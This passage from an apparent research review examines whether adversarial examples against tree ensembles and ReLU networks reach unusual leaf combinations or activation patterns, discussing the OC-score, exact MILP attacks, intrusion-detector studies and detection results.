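Finding the smallest change that takes an input into a given box is also easy. An attacker moves each feature that lies outside its interval to the nearest end and leaves the other features alone. The hard part is the number of boxes. A single tree with L leaves has only L boxes, but *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (2019) explains that the work of searching an ensemble's boxes should grow exponentially with the number of trees. Finding the smallest successful attack is NP-complete in general, so no known method is fast for every large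 ensemble.

### More configurations than training examples

Devos and colleagues counted the possible output configurations for ensembles trained on the California housing data, which contain about 20,600 examples with eight features each. They trained the ensembles with XGBoost, a widely used program for gradient-boosted trees, and allowed at most five tests between the root and any leaf, so each tree has up to 32 leaves. The second and fourth columns of the table are calculated from these figures.

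| Trees | Lists of leaves on paper | Possible configurations | Largest share that 20,600 examples could produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | up to 1.07 billion | 62,248 | 33% |
| 7 | up to 34 billion | 173,826 | 12% |
| 8 | up to 1.1 trillion | 385,214 | 5% |

Almost all combinations of leaves are impossible, but the possible ones still far outnumber the training examples. The last column assumes that no two examples share a combination, so the true shares are probably lower. Each added tree cuts existing boxes into smaller ones, and practical ensembles are much larger than these. Devos and colleagues used 100 trees in their later experiments on the same data.

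The counts do not measure how often natural inputs produce unseen configurations. If all 385,214 configurations were equally likely, about 95% of new natural inputs would have a configuration absent from training, but real inputs are much more concentrated in some configurations than others. Even so, with 100 trees, ordinary inputs might rarely match a training configuration exactly, so a detector that flagged every unseen configuration might reject most normal inputs. A useful measure has to reflect how far a configuration is from those produced in training.

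### The two hypotheses

In 2022, Devos and colleagues proposed two hypotheses about adversarial examples in tree ensembles:

- **H1:** certain minimal changes to an input cause large changes in its output configuration, and these change the prediction.
- **H2:** adversarial examples have highly unusual output configurations, exploiting the fact that the training data never produced most of the possible ones.

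H1 concerns how far the adversarial example's configuration is from that of the original input, and H2 concerns how far it is from those of the training data. The first distance can be large while the second is small, since an attack might replace dozens of leaves and arrive at a combination that is common among training inputs of the other class. Of the two, only H2 appears as a hypothesis in the peer-reviewed 2023 paper.

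Devos and colleagues base their argument for H2 on how trees learn. Training chooses tests that separate the classes, so most leaves favour one class, and a correctly classified positive input reaches mostly leaves that favour the positive class. An attacker changes a few features so that the input reaches different leaves in just enough trees to reverse the prediction. The input still reaches the same leaves in trees that don't test those features, so it ends up with a mixture of leaves favouring each class. Devos and colleagues infer that such mixtures are unusual, but this needs evidence, because natural inputs near the decision boundary may produce them too.

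Part of H1 is arithmetic. Suppose that each of 100 trees outputs +1 or −1 and that the outputs for an input sum to −60. Changing one tree's output from −1 to +1 raises the sum by 2, so an attacker has to move the input to a different leaf in at least 31 trees to make the sum positive. In boosted ensembles the leaf values differ in size, so changing the leaf in a few trees with large values may be enough.

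A small perturbation can change many leaves only if many trees have thresholds close to the input's values. Zhang and colleagues point out that trees in an ensemble are likely to share some thresholds, for instance when the features are pixels that can take only 256 values. A perturbation that crosses a shared threshold can change the leaf in several trees at once.

### Hamming distance and the OC-score

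The Hamming distance between two output configurations is the number of trees in which they have different leaves. If l⁽ᵐ⁾ and l′⁽ᵐ⁾ are the leaves of configurations o and o′ in tree m, then

h(o, o′) = Σₘ 1[l⁽ᵐ⁾ ≠ l′⁽ᵐ⁾]

The term 1[…] is 1 when the leaves differ and 0 when they match. Devos and colleagues note that Leo Breiman and Adele Cutler measure the proximity of two inputs in an equivalent way in their random forest manual, and that other researchers have used this measure for clustering.

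In this notation, the OC-score of an input x with predicted class ŷ is the smallest Hamming distance to R_ŷ, the configurations of the correctly classified training inputs from that class:

OC-score(x) = min h(OC(x), o′), taken over all o′ in R_ŷ

The score ranges from 0, when some reference input for the predicted class shares every leaf with x, to M, when none shares any. Separating the classes matters because when an attack changes only a few leaves, the adversarial example's configuration stays close to the original's. If the original resembles training inputs of its own class, a detector that searched both reference sets would find a near match among those inputs and give the adversarial example a low score.

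The Hamming distance counts how many leaves differ but ignores how much their values differ. The OC-score also measures distance from the training data rather than density, because it depends on a single nearest neighbour. A configuration scores 0 whether one odd training input produced it or thousands did.

### A worked example with five trees

For example, an ensemble might have five trees that each compare one feature with a threshold. A tree outputs +1 if the feature is at or above the threshold and −1 otherwise, and the ensemble predicts the sign of the sum. Three trees test feature 1, at thresholds of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. The other two test feature 2, at 0.50 and 0.60. In the training data, negative inputs are below 0.50 on both features, while positive inputs are at least 0.52 on feature 1 and at least 0.60 on feature 2.

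Five trees with two leaves each would give 2⁵ = 32 combinations of leaves if any leaf could occur with any other. The three thresholds on feature 1 divide its values into four ranges, and feature 2 has three ranges, so only 4 × 3 = 12 combinations are possible. The table shows the sum for each, followed by the OC-score in brackets.

| | Feature 2 below 0.50 | Feature 2 from 0.50 to below 0.60 | Feature 2 at least 0.60 |
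|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 below 0.50 | −5 (0) | −3 (1) | −1 (2) |
| Feature 1 from 0.50 to below 0.51 | −3 (1) | −1 (2) | +1 (2) |
| Feature 1 from 0.51 to below 0.52 | −1 (2) | +1 (2) | +3 (1) |
| Feature 1 at least 0.52 | +1 (2) | +3 (1) | +5 (0) |

The training inputs produce only two of the twelve, the ones with sums of −5 and +5.

An attacker starts with the negative input (0.49, 0.20), for which every tree outputs −1, and raises feature 1 to 0.53. This crosses three thresholds, so the sum rises from −5 to +1 and the prediction becomes positive. Every configuration in the positive reference set has +1 in all five trees. The changed input differs from them in the two trees that test feature 2, so its OC-score is 2.

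To get an OC-score of 0, the attacker would need all five trees to output +1. The nearest input that does this is (0.52, 0.60), which requires raising feature 2 by 0.40. The smallest successful attack raises feature 1 by only 0.03. Reaching a leaf combination seen in training therefore takes a perturbation about 13 times as large in the ℓ∞ norm, which is no longer a small change, and the resulting input looks like an ordinary positive one.

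The attack depends on the three thresholds for feature 1 being close together. Suppose the thresholds were 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80 instead, and all positive training inputs had a value of at least 0.80 on that feature. Twelve combinations would still be possible, and the training inputs would still produce only two of them, but raising feature 1 by 0.04 would change only one leaf and leave the sum at −3. The smallest successful attack would move the input to (0.65, 0.50), a change of 0.30 in the ℓ∞ norm, ten times as large as before. An unseen combination makes an ensemble vulnerable to small changes only if it gives the wrong prediction and lies close to the input.

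Not every unseen combination causes an error. With the original thresholds, suppose that random noise shifts each feature of (0.49, 0.20) by an amount drawn uniformly between −0.04 and 0.04. The noisy input has an unseen combination three times in eight, but the prediction changes only one time in eight. Most of the unseen combinations that the noise produces are therefore harmless, which is a problem for a simple version of the causal claim.

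The prediction for (0.53, 0.20) may not even be wrong. The training data fit a rule that uses only feature 1, and also a rule that uses only feature 2. If the true rule uses feature 1 with a cut-off between 0.49 and 0.53, the positive prediction is correct. Calling it an error relies on the proximity assumption, that such a small change does not alter the true label.

The example also makes rarity look the same as low confidence, because the OC-score in the table always equals (5 − |sum|)/2 and so depends only on the size of the sum. This is no longer true when some trees have larger leaf values. If the three trees that test feature 1 output +3 or −3, the same attack changes the sum from −11 to +7. The ensemble is now fairly confident in the positive class, but the OC-score is still 2, because the attack does not change which leaves the input reaches in the two trees that test feature 2.

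### Evidence from trained ensembles

To test H1, Devos and colleagues took 100 correctly classified test inputs in each of five splits of the data. They gave each input an adversarial perturbation that reversed the prediction and, separately, a random perturbation that altered the same number of features and had the same ℓ∞ norm. Overall, the adversarial perturbations changed which leaf the input reached in far more trees. The difference was smaller for datasets with few features, such as phoneme, which has five, because a random change is more likely to alter a feature that many trees test.

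Devos and colleagues did not find this surprising, since an attack cannot reverse a prediction without changing leaves. Random perturbations that happened to reverse the prediction would be a stricter comparison. The experiment also measured distance from the original input, so it gives little evidence of whether the new configurations were rare.

Zhang and colleagues' comparison of attacks on boosted trees bears more directly on rarity. It included an exact method that finds the smallest successful perturbation and RBA-Appr, an approximate attack from *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* that searches only regions containing training examples of another class. The table gives the average ℓ∞ norm of the perturbations each method found, with every feature scaled from 0 to 1. On covtype and MNIST, the exact method was so slow that its averages cover only 50 inputs, compared with 500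 for RBA-Appr.

| Dataset | Smallest successful perturbation | Perturbation found by RBA-Appr | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 0.222 | 0.247 | 1.1 |
| diabetes | 0.056 | 0.113 | 2.0 |
| covtype (forest cover) | 0.028 | 0.086 | 3.1 |
| webspam | 0.0008 | 0.051 | about 60 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.014 | 0.983 | about 70 |

As in the five-tree example, reaching a combination of leaves seen in training took a larger change, and on webspam and MNIST the change was much larger. The ratio for MNIST probably overstates the difference. An ensemble with hundreds of trees divides a 784-dimensional space into tiny boxes, so even an unaltered test digit may be far from every box that contains a training digit. A fairer comparison would use the distance from an unaltered test digit to the nearest box that contains a training digit of the same class.

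The same figures raise a problem for the necessity claim. On the two-class webspam dataset, an average perturbation of 0.051 was enough to give an input the same leaves as a training example of the other class. With the whole training set as reference, the changed input's OC-score would be 0. This refutes the claim only if a change of up to 5% of each feature's range counts as small. On breast-cancer, the perturbations that produced such a match were only 11% larger than the smallest successful ones, but both were about a quarter of a feature's range, which is not obviously small.

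Attacks could also reach rare configurations without seeking them. Zhang and colleagues' method starts from an input that the ensemble already gets wrong. It then replaces leaves, usually in one tree at a time, as long as this brings the input closer to the original and keeps the prediction wrong. The search uses the trees but not the training data, so it cannot select configurations for being rare. If most configurations near the original are unseen, the search will usually end in an unseen one. This would support the correlation claim but not the causal claim.

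### A theorem about unlikely configurations

The 2023 paper by Devos and colleagues adds a theoretical argument for the OC-score. It defines the probability of a configuration o as the probability that a natural input X lies in its box:

P_X(o) = P(X ∈ box(o))

A configuration is unlikely if this probability is below a chosen threshold ε. To be unusual, an unlikely configuration must also have few natural inputs near it. Let P_w(o) be the probability that a natural input's configuration differs from o in at most w leaves. An unlikely configuration o_ε is unusual if

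P_w(o_ε) ≤ P_w(o)

for every distance w up to the number of trees and every configuration o that is not unlikely.

Devos and colleagues make two assumptions. One is that no two splits in the ensemble are identical. The other is that adversarial examples have unusual configurations. Their theorem then states that

E[OC-score(x)] < E[OC-score(x_ε)]

where x is a random natural input whose configuration is not unlikely and x_ε is a random natural input whose configuration is unlikely. The averages also run over possible reference sets.

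A simplified derivation shows why this should hold. Suppose that the reference set consists of n natural inputs drawn independently, and ignore its division into classes. The OC-score of an input with configuration o exceeds w if all n reference inputs differ from o in more than w leaves, which has probability (1 − P_w(o))ⁿ. Adding these probabilities for every w from 0 to M − 1 gives the expected score:

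E[OC-score] = Σ_w (1 − P_w(o))ⁿ

At every distance w, P_w is no larger for an unusual configuration than for a likely one, so every term of the sum is at least as large. At w = 0, P_w is the probability of the configuration itself, which is lower for the unusual configuration, so that term is larger and the expected score is higher. A configuration with a probability of 1% is missing from about one in 23,000 randomly drawn reference sets of 1,000 inputs, while one with a probability of 0.001% is missing from 99% of them.

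This version of the argument still works when splits are duplicated, as Zhang and colleagues expect in practice. It also shows that the theorem is close to the definition of "unusual". Few natural inputs have configurations near an unusual one, and the OC-score measures the distance to the nearest configuration that a natural input has.

The inequality is about two natural inputs, x and x_ε, both drawn from the distribution p(X), whereas an attacker chooses adversarial examples by searching for errors. The argument involves adversarial examples only through H2, the assumption that their configurations are unusual.

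In the five-tree example, this assumption fails if the condition has to hold at every distance. Suppose that half of all natural inputs have the configuration with sum −5 and the other half have the one with sum +5. The adversarial example combines three leaves from the negative configuration with two from the positive one, so its P₃ is 1, while P₃ is only one half for either natural configuration. The adversarial configuration is unlikely but not unusual, because it lies between the two groups. Its OC-score is still 2, because the score uses only the reference set for the predicted class. Restricting the definition in the same way would solve the problem in this example.

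Even if the assumption holds, the theorem compares unlikely configurations only with likely ones. A detector must also accept natural inputs with unlikely configurations, which fall on the high-scoring side of the inequality. In a large ensemble, most natural inputs could have unlikely configurations.

A higher average score does not guarantee good detection either. Suppose every natural input scored 1, while nine out of ten adversarial examples scored 0 and the tenth scored 20. The adversarial examples would average 2, twice the natural average, but the AUC would be 0.1, far worse than chance.

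## Experiments on leaf combinations in tree ensembles

In 2023, Devos and colleagues measured how well OC-scores separate adversarial examples from natural inputs, using eight datasets, three kinds of tree ensemble and four attacks. Researchers at Linköping University later tested the OC-score and two alternatives on network traffic, where the OC-score gave less consistent results. Two studies with other aims, one of sudden oscillations in predictions and one of intrusion detectors, are also relevant to the hypothesis.

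### Exact attacks on tree ensembles

In 2016, Alex Kantchelian, Doug Tygar and Anthony Joseph published an exact method for finding the smallest change that reverses a tree ensemble's prediction. It turns the search into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (Chandra, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method and describes its main parts. Each test in a tree has a variable that is 1 if the input passes and 0 if it fails, and each leaf has a variable that is 1 if the input reaches it. The constraints allow only one leaf per tree and keep the tests consistent, so that an income below 30,000 is also below 40,000. The ensemble's output is a weighted sum of the leaf variables, and the solver looks for the closest input that gives this sum the wrong sign.

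If the solver finishes, it has either found the smallest successful change or proved that none exists within a given distance. An attack that searches only some of the possibilities can't provide such a proof.

Kantchelian and his co-authors also tried to harden ensembles by adding adversarial examples to the training data. In *Fast Evasion Detection & Alert Management in Tree-Ensemble-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani report that this kind of training made adversarial examples easier to find in tree models they verified, but they give no figures.

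### The 2023 experiment

Devos and colleagues used datasets with 13,800 to 581,000 examples and 8 to 784 features. They include house prices, forest cover, web spam and two image tasks, telling handwritten 2s from 4s and telling pullovers from coats. On each dataset, the group trained XGBoost ensembles, random forests and GROOT forests, all with 50 to 100 trees. GROOT is a training method that chooses tests that are harder for an attacker to exploit.

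They divided each dataset into five parts, trained on four of them and attacked inputs from the fifth, repeating this until every part had served as the test data. Each of four attacks produced 500 adversarial examples per round:

- **Kantchelian** finds the smallest successful change in the ℓ∞ norm. The group used a search based on the verification tool Veritas, which gives the same result about ten times faster than the original program.
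- **LT-attack** is Zhang and colleagues' search through leaf tuples.
- **Veritas** searches within a fixed distance of the original for the input with the most confident wrong prediction.
- **Cube** makes random changes and keeps those that move the prediction towards the wrong label. It needs only the ensemble's predictions, while the other attacks use the trees themselves.

The test set for each round combined these 2,000 adversarial examples with 2,000 unmodified inputs.

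Devos and colleagues compared the OC-score with four other scores. Ambiguity is 1 − |2p − 1|, where p is the predicted probability of the positive class, so it is 1 when p is 0.5 and 0.02 when p is 0.99. An isolation forest splits the training data at random values of random features and treats inputs isolated by few splits as anomalies. The local outlier factor compares how densely training inputs surround a new input with how densely they surround its neighbours. ML-LOO, a method from research on neural networks, sets each feature to zero in turn and measures how much the resulting changes in the prediction vary.

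The table gives the AUC of each score for XGBoost over all four attacks. The averages in the last row are calculated from the figures above them.

| Dataset | OC-score | Ambiguity | Isolation forest | Local outlier factor | ML-LOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| calhouse (house prices) | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| electricity | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| covtype (forest cover) | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
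| higgs | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| ijcnn1 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| mnist2v4 (digits) | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| fmnist2v4 (clothing) | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| webspam | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| Average | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.69 |

Results for random forests were similar. The OC-score had an AUC between 0.91 and 1.00, the isolation forest between 0.46 and 0.63, and the local outlier factor between 0.59 and 0.81.

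### Rare leaves and rare inputs

These figures are the most direct comparison so far between rare internal states and rare inputs, because every detector scored the same adversarial and natural inputs. On XGBoost, the isolation forest and the local outlier factor did little better than chance, while the OC-score ranked an adversarial example above a natural input at least 90% of the time. The first two detectors should have caught the adversarial examples if the attacks had mainly moved inputs into sparse parts of input space. For these models and attacks, the results strongly support the correlation claim.

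However, the OC-score has an advantage unrelated to leaves, because it compares an input only with training inputs of the predicted class. Suppose an attacker changes a few pixels of a handwritten 2 and the ensemble labels the result a 4. The image still resembles the 2s in the training data, so an anomaly detector trained on both digits does not flag it. The OC-score compares the image only with 4s. A detector that measured pixel distance to the nearest training 4 might also flag it, without using any information about the trees.

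None of the four rival scores compares the input with its predicted class. Testing one that does would show how much of the OC-score's success comes from the leaves and how much from this comparison. The published results show that adversarial examples have leaf combinations that are unusual for the class the model assigns them. This is a weaker finding than showing that the combinations are unusual among all training inputs.

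The group also ran the isolation forest and the local outlier factor with default settings. For the four largest datasets, they trained the local outlier factor on at most 20,000 examples, because using all of them took hours. Better tuning might have improved the anomaly detectors' results somewhat.

### Confidence and robust training

An adversarial example that barely crosses the decision boundary usually gets an uncertain prediction, so a rare leaf combination might only reflect low confidence. Comparing the four attacks tests this, because Kantchelian and LT-attack stop just past the boundary and produce low-confidence errors, while Veritas and Cube produce high-confidence ones. The table gives the average AUC for each group of attacks.

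| | XGBoost, low confidence | XGBoost, high confidence | Random forest, low | Random forest, high | GROOT, low | GROOT, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC-score | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Ambiguity | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| Isolation forest | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| ML-LOO | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.43 |

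Ambiguity, which measures how uncertain a prediction is, detects low-confidence attacks better than the OC-score does. XGBoost is very confident about most natural inputs, so an uncertain prediction stands out. On high-confidence attacks, ambiguity falls to 0.63 while the OC-score reaches 0.97. The leaves therefore provide information beyond the prediction's confidence.

Devos and colleagues also sorted the test inputs by confidence and measured how accurately each detector classified inputs within a sliding window of similar confidence. The OC-score stayed accurate over the whole range, and ambiguity was more accurate only where confidence was lowest. Differences in confidence therefore don't explain the high OC-scores of adversarial examples. Perturbation size could still contribute, because a larger change to an input tends to change more of the leaves that the input reaches, whether or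 not it misleads the ensemble.

The contrast between rare leaves and rare inputs is much weaker for GROOT. The local outlier factor scored 0.90 on high-confidence attacks, against 0.93 for the OC-score, and 0.84 against 0.85 over all attacks on covtype. Devos and colleagues explain that attackers must make larger changes to fool robust ensembles, which turns some adversarial examples into ordinary outliers.

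In 2022, Devos and colleagues reported the median size of the smallest successful change, with every feature scaled from 0 to 1. On covtype it was 0.014 for XGBoost and 0.5 for GROOT, and on the digits it was 0.032 and 0.4. A change of half a feature's range is not small, so many of these inputs fit the definition of an adversarial example poorly. GROOT was more robust than XGBoost on covtype but less accurate, at 69% compared with 89%.

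### Reference set, attack rate and informed attackers

Reducing the reference set to a tenth of its size lowered the OC-score's AUC only slightly. On covtype, this still left 41,700 reference inputs and cut the time needed to compute a score by 97%. The score seems to work because adversarial examples differ from the nearest reference input in clearly more leaves than natural inputs do. If detection depended on whether training had ever produced a given leaf combination, it should have become much worse, because many more natural inputs must lack an exact match in the smaller reference set.

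In 2022, Devos and colleagues varied the ratio of natural to adversarial inputs from 1:1 to 10:1, and the AUC stayed fairly stable, as one would expect. Their 2023 sliding-window analysis depends more on this ratio because it used the median score of the whole test set as the threshold, which is sensible only when half of the inputs are adversarial.

None of the four attacks takes the OC-score into account, so these results say little about an informed attacker. Kantchelian's exact method suggests a way to test one. Suppose the detector accepts OC-scores up to t, and let o′ be a reference configuration for the class that the attacker wants. If z(m, l) is the variable for leaf l of tree m, the attacker can add the constraint

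Σₘ z(m, o′⁽ᵐ⁾) ≥ M − t

This requires the altered input to share at least M − t of its M leaves with o′. Solving one such program for each reference configuration would find the smallest adversarial example that the detector accepts. If none of the programs had a solution within the allowed perturbation, the necessity claim would hold for that input and threshold. Solving hundreds of thousands of programs would take a lot of computation, but an attacker could start with the nearest reference configurations.

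### Counterexample regions in network traffic

In 2024, Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani introduced Iceman, which detects adversarial examples aimed at intrusion detection systems. These systems classify network traffic as an attack or as benign. Before deployment, the verification tool VoTE searches around each correctly classified training or validation input for boxes of slightly changed inputs that the system misclassifies. Iceman stores these boxes and flags new inputs that lie in or near them, without measuring rarity.

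Iceman stores the regions as a set of intervals for each feature, without recording which intervals come from the same region. For each new input, it checks which features fall within the stored intervals and gives more weight to the features that matter most to the ensemble. An input could therefore match intervals from several different regions without lying in any of them. The OC-score, in contrast, depends on how leaves occur together.

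Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani compared Iceman with the OC-score on four datasets, using between about 2,000 and 23,000 adversarial examples and as many natural inputs.

| Dataset | Ensemble | AUC with OC-score | AUC with Iceman |
|---|---|---|---|
| APA-DDoS | XGBoost, 50 trees | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| CIC-IoT-2023 | XGBoost, 25 trees | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| HCRL-Survival-Analysis | Random forest, 50 trees | 1.00 | 0.99 |
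| CIC-IoV-2024 | Random forest, 25 trees | 0.38 | 1.00 |

The OC-score failed on two of the four datasets. Neither the type of ensemble nor the number of trees explains this, because the score worked well on the other XGBoost model, which had only 25 trees, and on the other random forest.

These AUCs probably do not measure the same thing as those from 2023. The OC-score's accuracy, true-positive rate and true-negative rate are consistent with each other only if about a quarter of the inputs were positive on APA-DDoS and about three quarters on CIC-IoV-2024, yet half the inputs were adversarial in both cases. "Positive" therefore seems to mean a network attack, not an adversarial input. If so, the AUCs measure how well the system distinguished attacks from benign traffic after the detector had corrected its labels. The poor results are still evidence against the OC-score as a defence, but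 they don't show how much the scores of adversarial and natural inputs overlapped.

Iceman had an advantage because VoTE both built its regions and helped generate the attacks. Iceman's success shows that errors near new inputs tend to occur in the same places as errors near training inputs. This is consistent with the hypothesis, because leaf combinations that training never produced could fill those places. It is also consistent with the simpler explanation that the ensemble's decision boundary is badly placed there, regardless of which leaves the inputs reach.

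### An autoencoder for vehicle networks

*Real-Time Evasion Detection in Tree Ensemble Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems* (Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2025) presents Maverick, a detector that uses leaf combinations. It protects systems that monitor messages between a car's electronic control units. On the faster networks, a detector has about 112 microseconds to check each message. The OC-score took about 6,300 microseconds on one dataset and 31,500 on another, because it compares every message with the whole reference set.

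Maverick replaces this comparison with an autoencoder trained to reproduce the leaf lists of correctly classified training messages. If the autoencoder reproduces a new message's list poorly, Maverick treats the message as a likely evasion. This check took 74 and 56 microseconds on the two datasets. Over five rounds on each dataset, Maverick's average AUC was 1.000 and 0.999, while the OC-score's was 1.000 on both.

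Maverick assumes the hypothesis. Its lemma, credited to Devos and colleagues, states that a normal input's leaf list is closer to the reference set than an adversarial example's, but their theorem concerned only averages. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani then prove that a clipped reconstruction error preserves the order of the distances. When both lists contain whole-number leaf labels, this error equals the Hamming distance divided by √M, so the proof restates the lemma on a different scale. It does not show that an autoencoder will reproduce the lists of natural messages better than those of adversarial ones. The group tested that by experiment.

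One of the two datasets was CIC-IoV-2024, on which the OC-score had done worse than chance in the Iceman study. The new experiment used a random forest with 254 trees instead of 25 and a different attack, in which the attacker trained a substitute model on intercepted messages and attacked that, without targeting the detector. A larger forest gives the score a finer scale, and adversarial examples that transfer from a substitute model may have to go further past the boundary. Either difference could explain the improvement, but the two studies do not separate their effects.

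Maverick also contains a set of smaller autoencoders, each trained on one type of network attack, which identify the original type of an altered message. They were right for 93% of altered messages on one dataset and all of them on the other, so the altered messages still resembled their original type. This fits the earlier concern about the 2023 experiment, that a detector may succeed largely because an adversarial example does not resemble its assigned class.

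### Training data around robustness violations

Chandra and colleagues examined the training data around a model's robustness violations, which are small input changes that alter its prediction. They took a published, robustly trained ensemble of 60 trees for the ijcnn1 dataset and sampled 2,200 test inputs. Using a verification tool to search for violations with changes of at most 0.004, they found 258. They then sorted these by the training inputs within 0.004 of the test input.

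| Category | Training inputs nearby | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipated | At least two, with different labels | 35 (14%) |
| Unanticipated | At least two, all with the same label | 137 (53%) |
| Inconclusive | Fewer than two | 86 (33%) |

In the anticipated cases, the labels in the data change nearby, so an accurate model must have a boundary there, and a lack of training data is not the cause. The inconclusive cases are consistent with models failing where data are sparse. But the most common violations occurred where several training inputs lay nearby and all had the same label, which is hard to explain by sparse data alone.

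The unanticipated cases fit the hypothesis about leaves better. In each case, the ensemble gives the original and changed inputs different predictions, so one prediction disagrees with the label of every nearby training input. The input with that prediction cannot share all its leaves with any nearby training input that the ensemble classifies correctly, because inputs with identical leaves get identical predictions. It may still share them all with a more distant training input, since a box can be narrow in one feature and very wide in another. Chandra and colleagues did not record leaf combinations, so their counts don't show how many of the 137 cases involved a combination absent from training.

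The share of violations that were anticipated also varied across the ten ensembles in the study, from none to all. On the diabetes data, 389 of the 392 violations for the robust model were anticipated, while on webspam none of the 461 were. Part of this variation comes from the distance used, which was 0.036 for the diabetes model and 0.004 for webspam. If many of a model's violations lie at real boundaries between classes, fewer are left for the hypothesis to explain.

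The study mainly examined glitches, which are narrow ranges of one feature in which the prediction switches and then switches back. Chandra and colleagues proved that a glitch in a tree ensemble requires two different trees to test the feature at thresholds within that range. Suppose one tree outputs +2 below 0.50 and −1 otherwise, while another outputs −1 below 0.51 and +2 otherwise. The sum is +1 below 0.50, −2 between the thresholds and +1 above them. If every training input is labelled positive and none lies between 0.50 and 0.51, the ensemble fits the training data perfectly. The two −1 leaves never occurred together in training, and their combination produces the error between the thresholds. This example shows that an unseen combination can cause an error, but not how often this happens in practice.

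In an ensemble that predicts breast cancer, Chandra and colleagues found a glitch in a feature describing the shape of cells. As the feature rose from 0.0507 to 0.0526 and then to 0.0539, the predicted probability of malignancy went from 0.80 to 0.29 and back to 0.71. Three oncologists independently confirmed that this was an anomaly. However, the record gives the standard error of the cell radius as −0.6, which is impossible, so the glitch lies off the data manifold and is weak evidence about errors on ordinary-looking inputs. Chandra and colleagues conjecture that most glitches arise where training data are lacking, but have not yet tested this.

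### An exact search on intrusion detectors

A large number of unseen leaf combinations does not guarantee that an attacker can exploit them. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) solved the evasion problem exactly for a random forest with 100 trees and an XGBoost ensemble with 300, both trained to detect network attacks in a corrected version of the CIC-IDS2017 data. The attacker could change 42 of the 82 features, such as the size and timing of the packets it sent, but not the server's responses or the protocol flags. Zaro limited the size of the changes on a standardised logarithmic scale, where a limit of 0.2 let the attacker roughly double a typical feature and a limit of 0.5 let it multiply one by about five.

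Zaro used Kantchelian's formulation on up to 200 records from each of six attack families, repeating the experiment with five random seeds. A record counted as certified if the solver proved that no permitted change would get it past the detector. Because the solver left 49 cases undecided, the certified rates are ranges.

| Limit on changes | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 99.8% to 99.9% | 100.0% |
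| 0.5 | 98.8% to 99.3% | 99.3% to 99.7% |

The solver found only 55 successful evasions in about 20,000 searches across all runs (the number of searches is estimated from the sample sizes). Zaro had not expected the trees to resist evasion so well.

Zaro did not count leaf combinations, but an ensemble with 300 trees almost certainly has many that no training example produced, including some within the attacker's reach. If so, nearly all the unseen combinations within reach still gave the right prediction. Most unseen combinations would then be harmless, as in the five-tree example, and that would be evidence against the simple version of the causal claim.

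Zaro suggests that the trees may be robust because they test features that the attacker cannot change, but has not verified this. Such tests would keep many leaves fixed, so the attacker could not replace enough of them. The detection threshold may also have helped. Zaro set it so that only 1% of benign traffic triggered an alarm, and an altered record had to score below it to escape detection. The result could be different with a higher threshold or an attacker who can change more features.

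The same ensembles did much worse on attack families that were absent from training. On average, the random forest detected 76.2% of the records from these families and XGBoost detected 40.2%. The missed records are errors that occurred without any perturbation, so they could be used to test the causal claim. High OC-scores for these records would show that unusual leaf combinations accompany natural errors as well as adversarial ones. If the records instead reached leaf combinations that were common among benign training records, that would show that the ensembles can make errors without unusual combinations.

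## Activation patterns and linear regions in ReLU networks

A ReLU network's activation pattern records which units are on and which are off for a given input. Each pattern belongs to one region of input space, just as each combination of leaves in a tree ensemble belongs to one box. Natural inputs almost never repeat a pattern exactly, so an unseen pattern is hardly evidence of an attack. The distance between an input's pattern and previously seen ones is more informative.

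### Regions and their linear functions

The toy network has inputs a and b, and its two hidden units apply a ReLU to a − b and a + b − 1. Suppose its score is twice the first unit's activation minus three times the second's, and it predicts class A when the score is positive and class B when it is negative. Each unit switches between on and off along a straight line in the input plane. The two lines cross, so they divide the plane into four regions, and the score is a different linear function on each.

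| a − b unit | a + b − 1 unit | Score |
|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 |
| on | off | 2a − 2b |
| off | on | −3a − 3b + 3 |
| on | on | −a − 5b + 3 |

Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, proved that the set of inputs sharing an activation pattern is convex, however deep the network is. They call this set an activation region rather than a linear region, because the network can occasionally compute the same linear function on two neighbouring sets, for example when a whole layer is off. This is rare for typical weights. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) assumes it never happens and treats activation regions and linear regions as identical.

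When one unit switches, the network gains or loses only that unit's contribution. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) proves more generally that two patterns differing in one unit have linear maps that differ by a matrix of rank one. The Hamming distance between two patterns, the number of units in which they differ, therefore limits the rank of the difference between their linear maps, but not its size, because a single unit can have a large weight.

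A tree's output jumps when an input reaches a different leaf, but a ReLU network's score changes without a jump when an input crosses into a new region, because a unit's activation is zero at the moment it switches. With a at 0.6, raising b from 0.30 to 0.45 switches the a + b − 1 unit on and lowers the score from 0.60 to 0.15, which leaves the prediction at class A. Raising b further to 0.50 lowers the score to −0.10 and reverses the prediction, although both units stay on. An adversarial example for a network can therefore have the same activation pattern as the original input.

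### How many regions there are

In a network with one hidden layer, each unit switches along a flat surface. If the layer has m units in general position and the input has n features, the number of regions is

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n)

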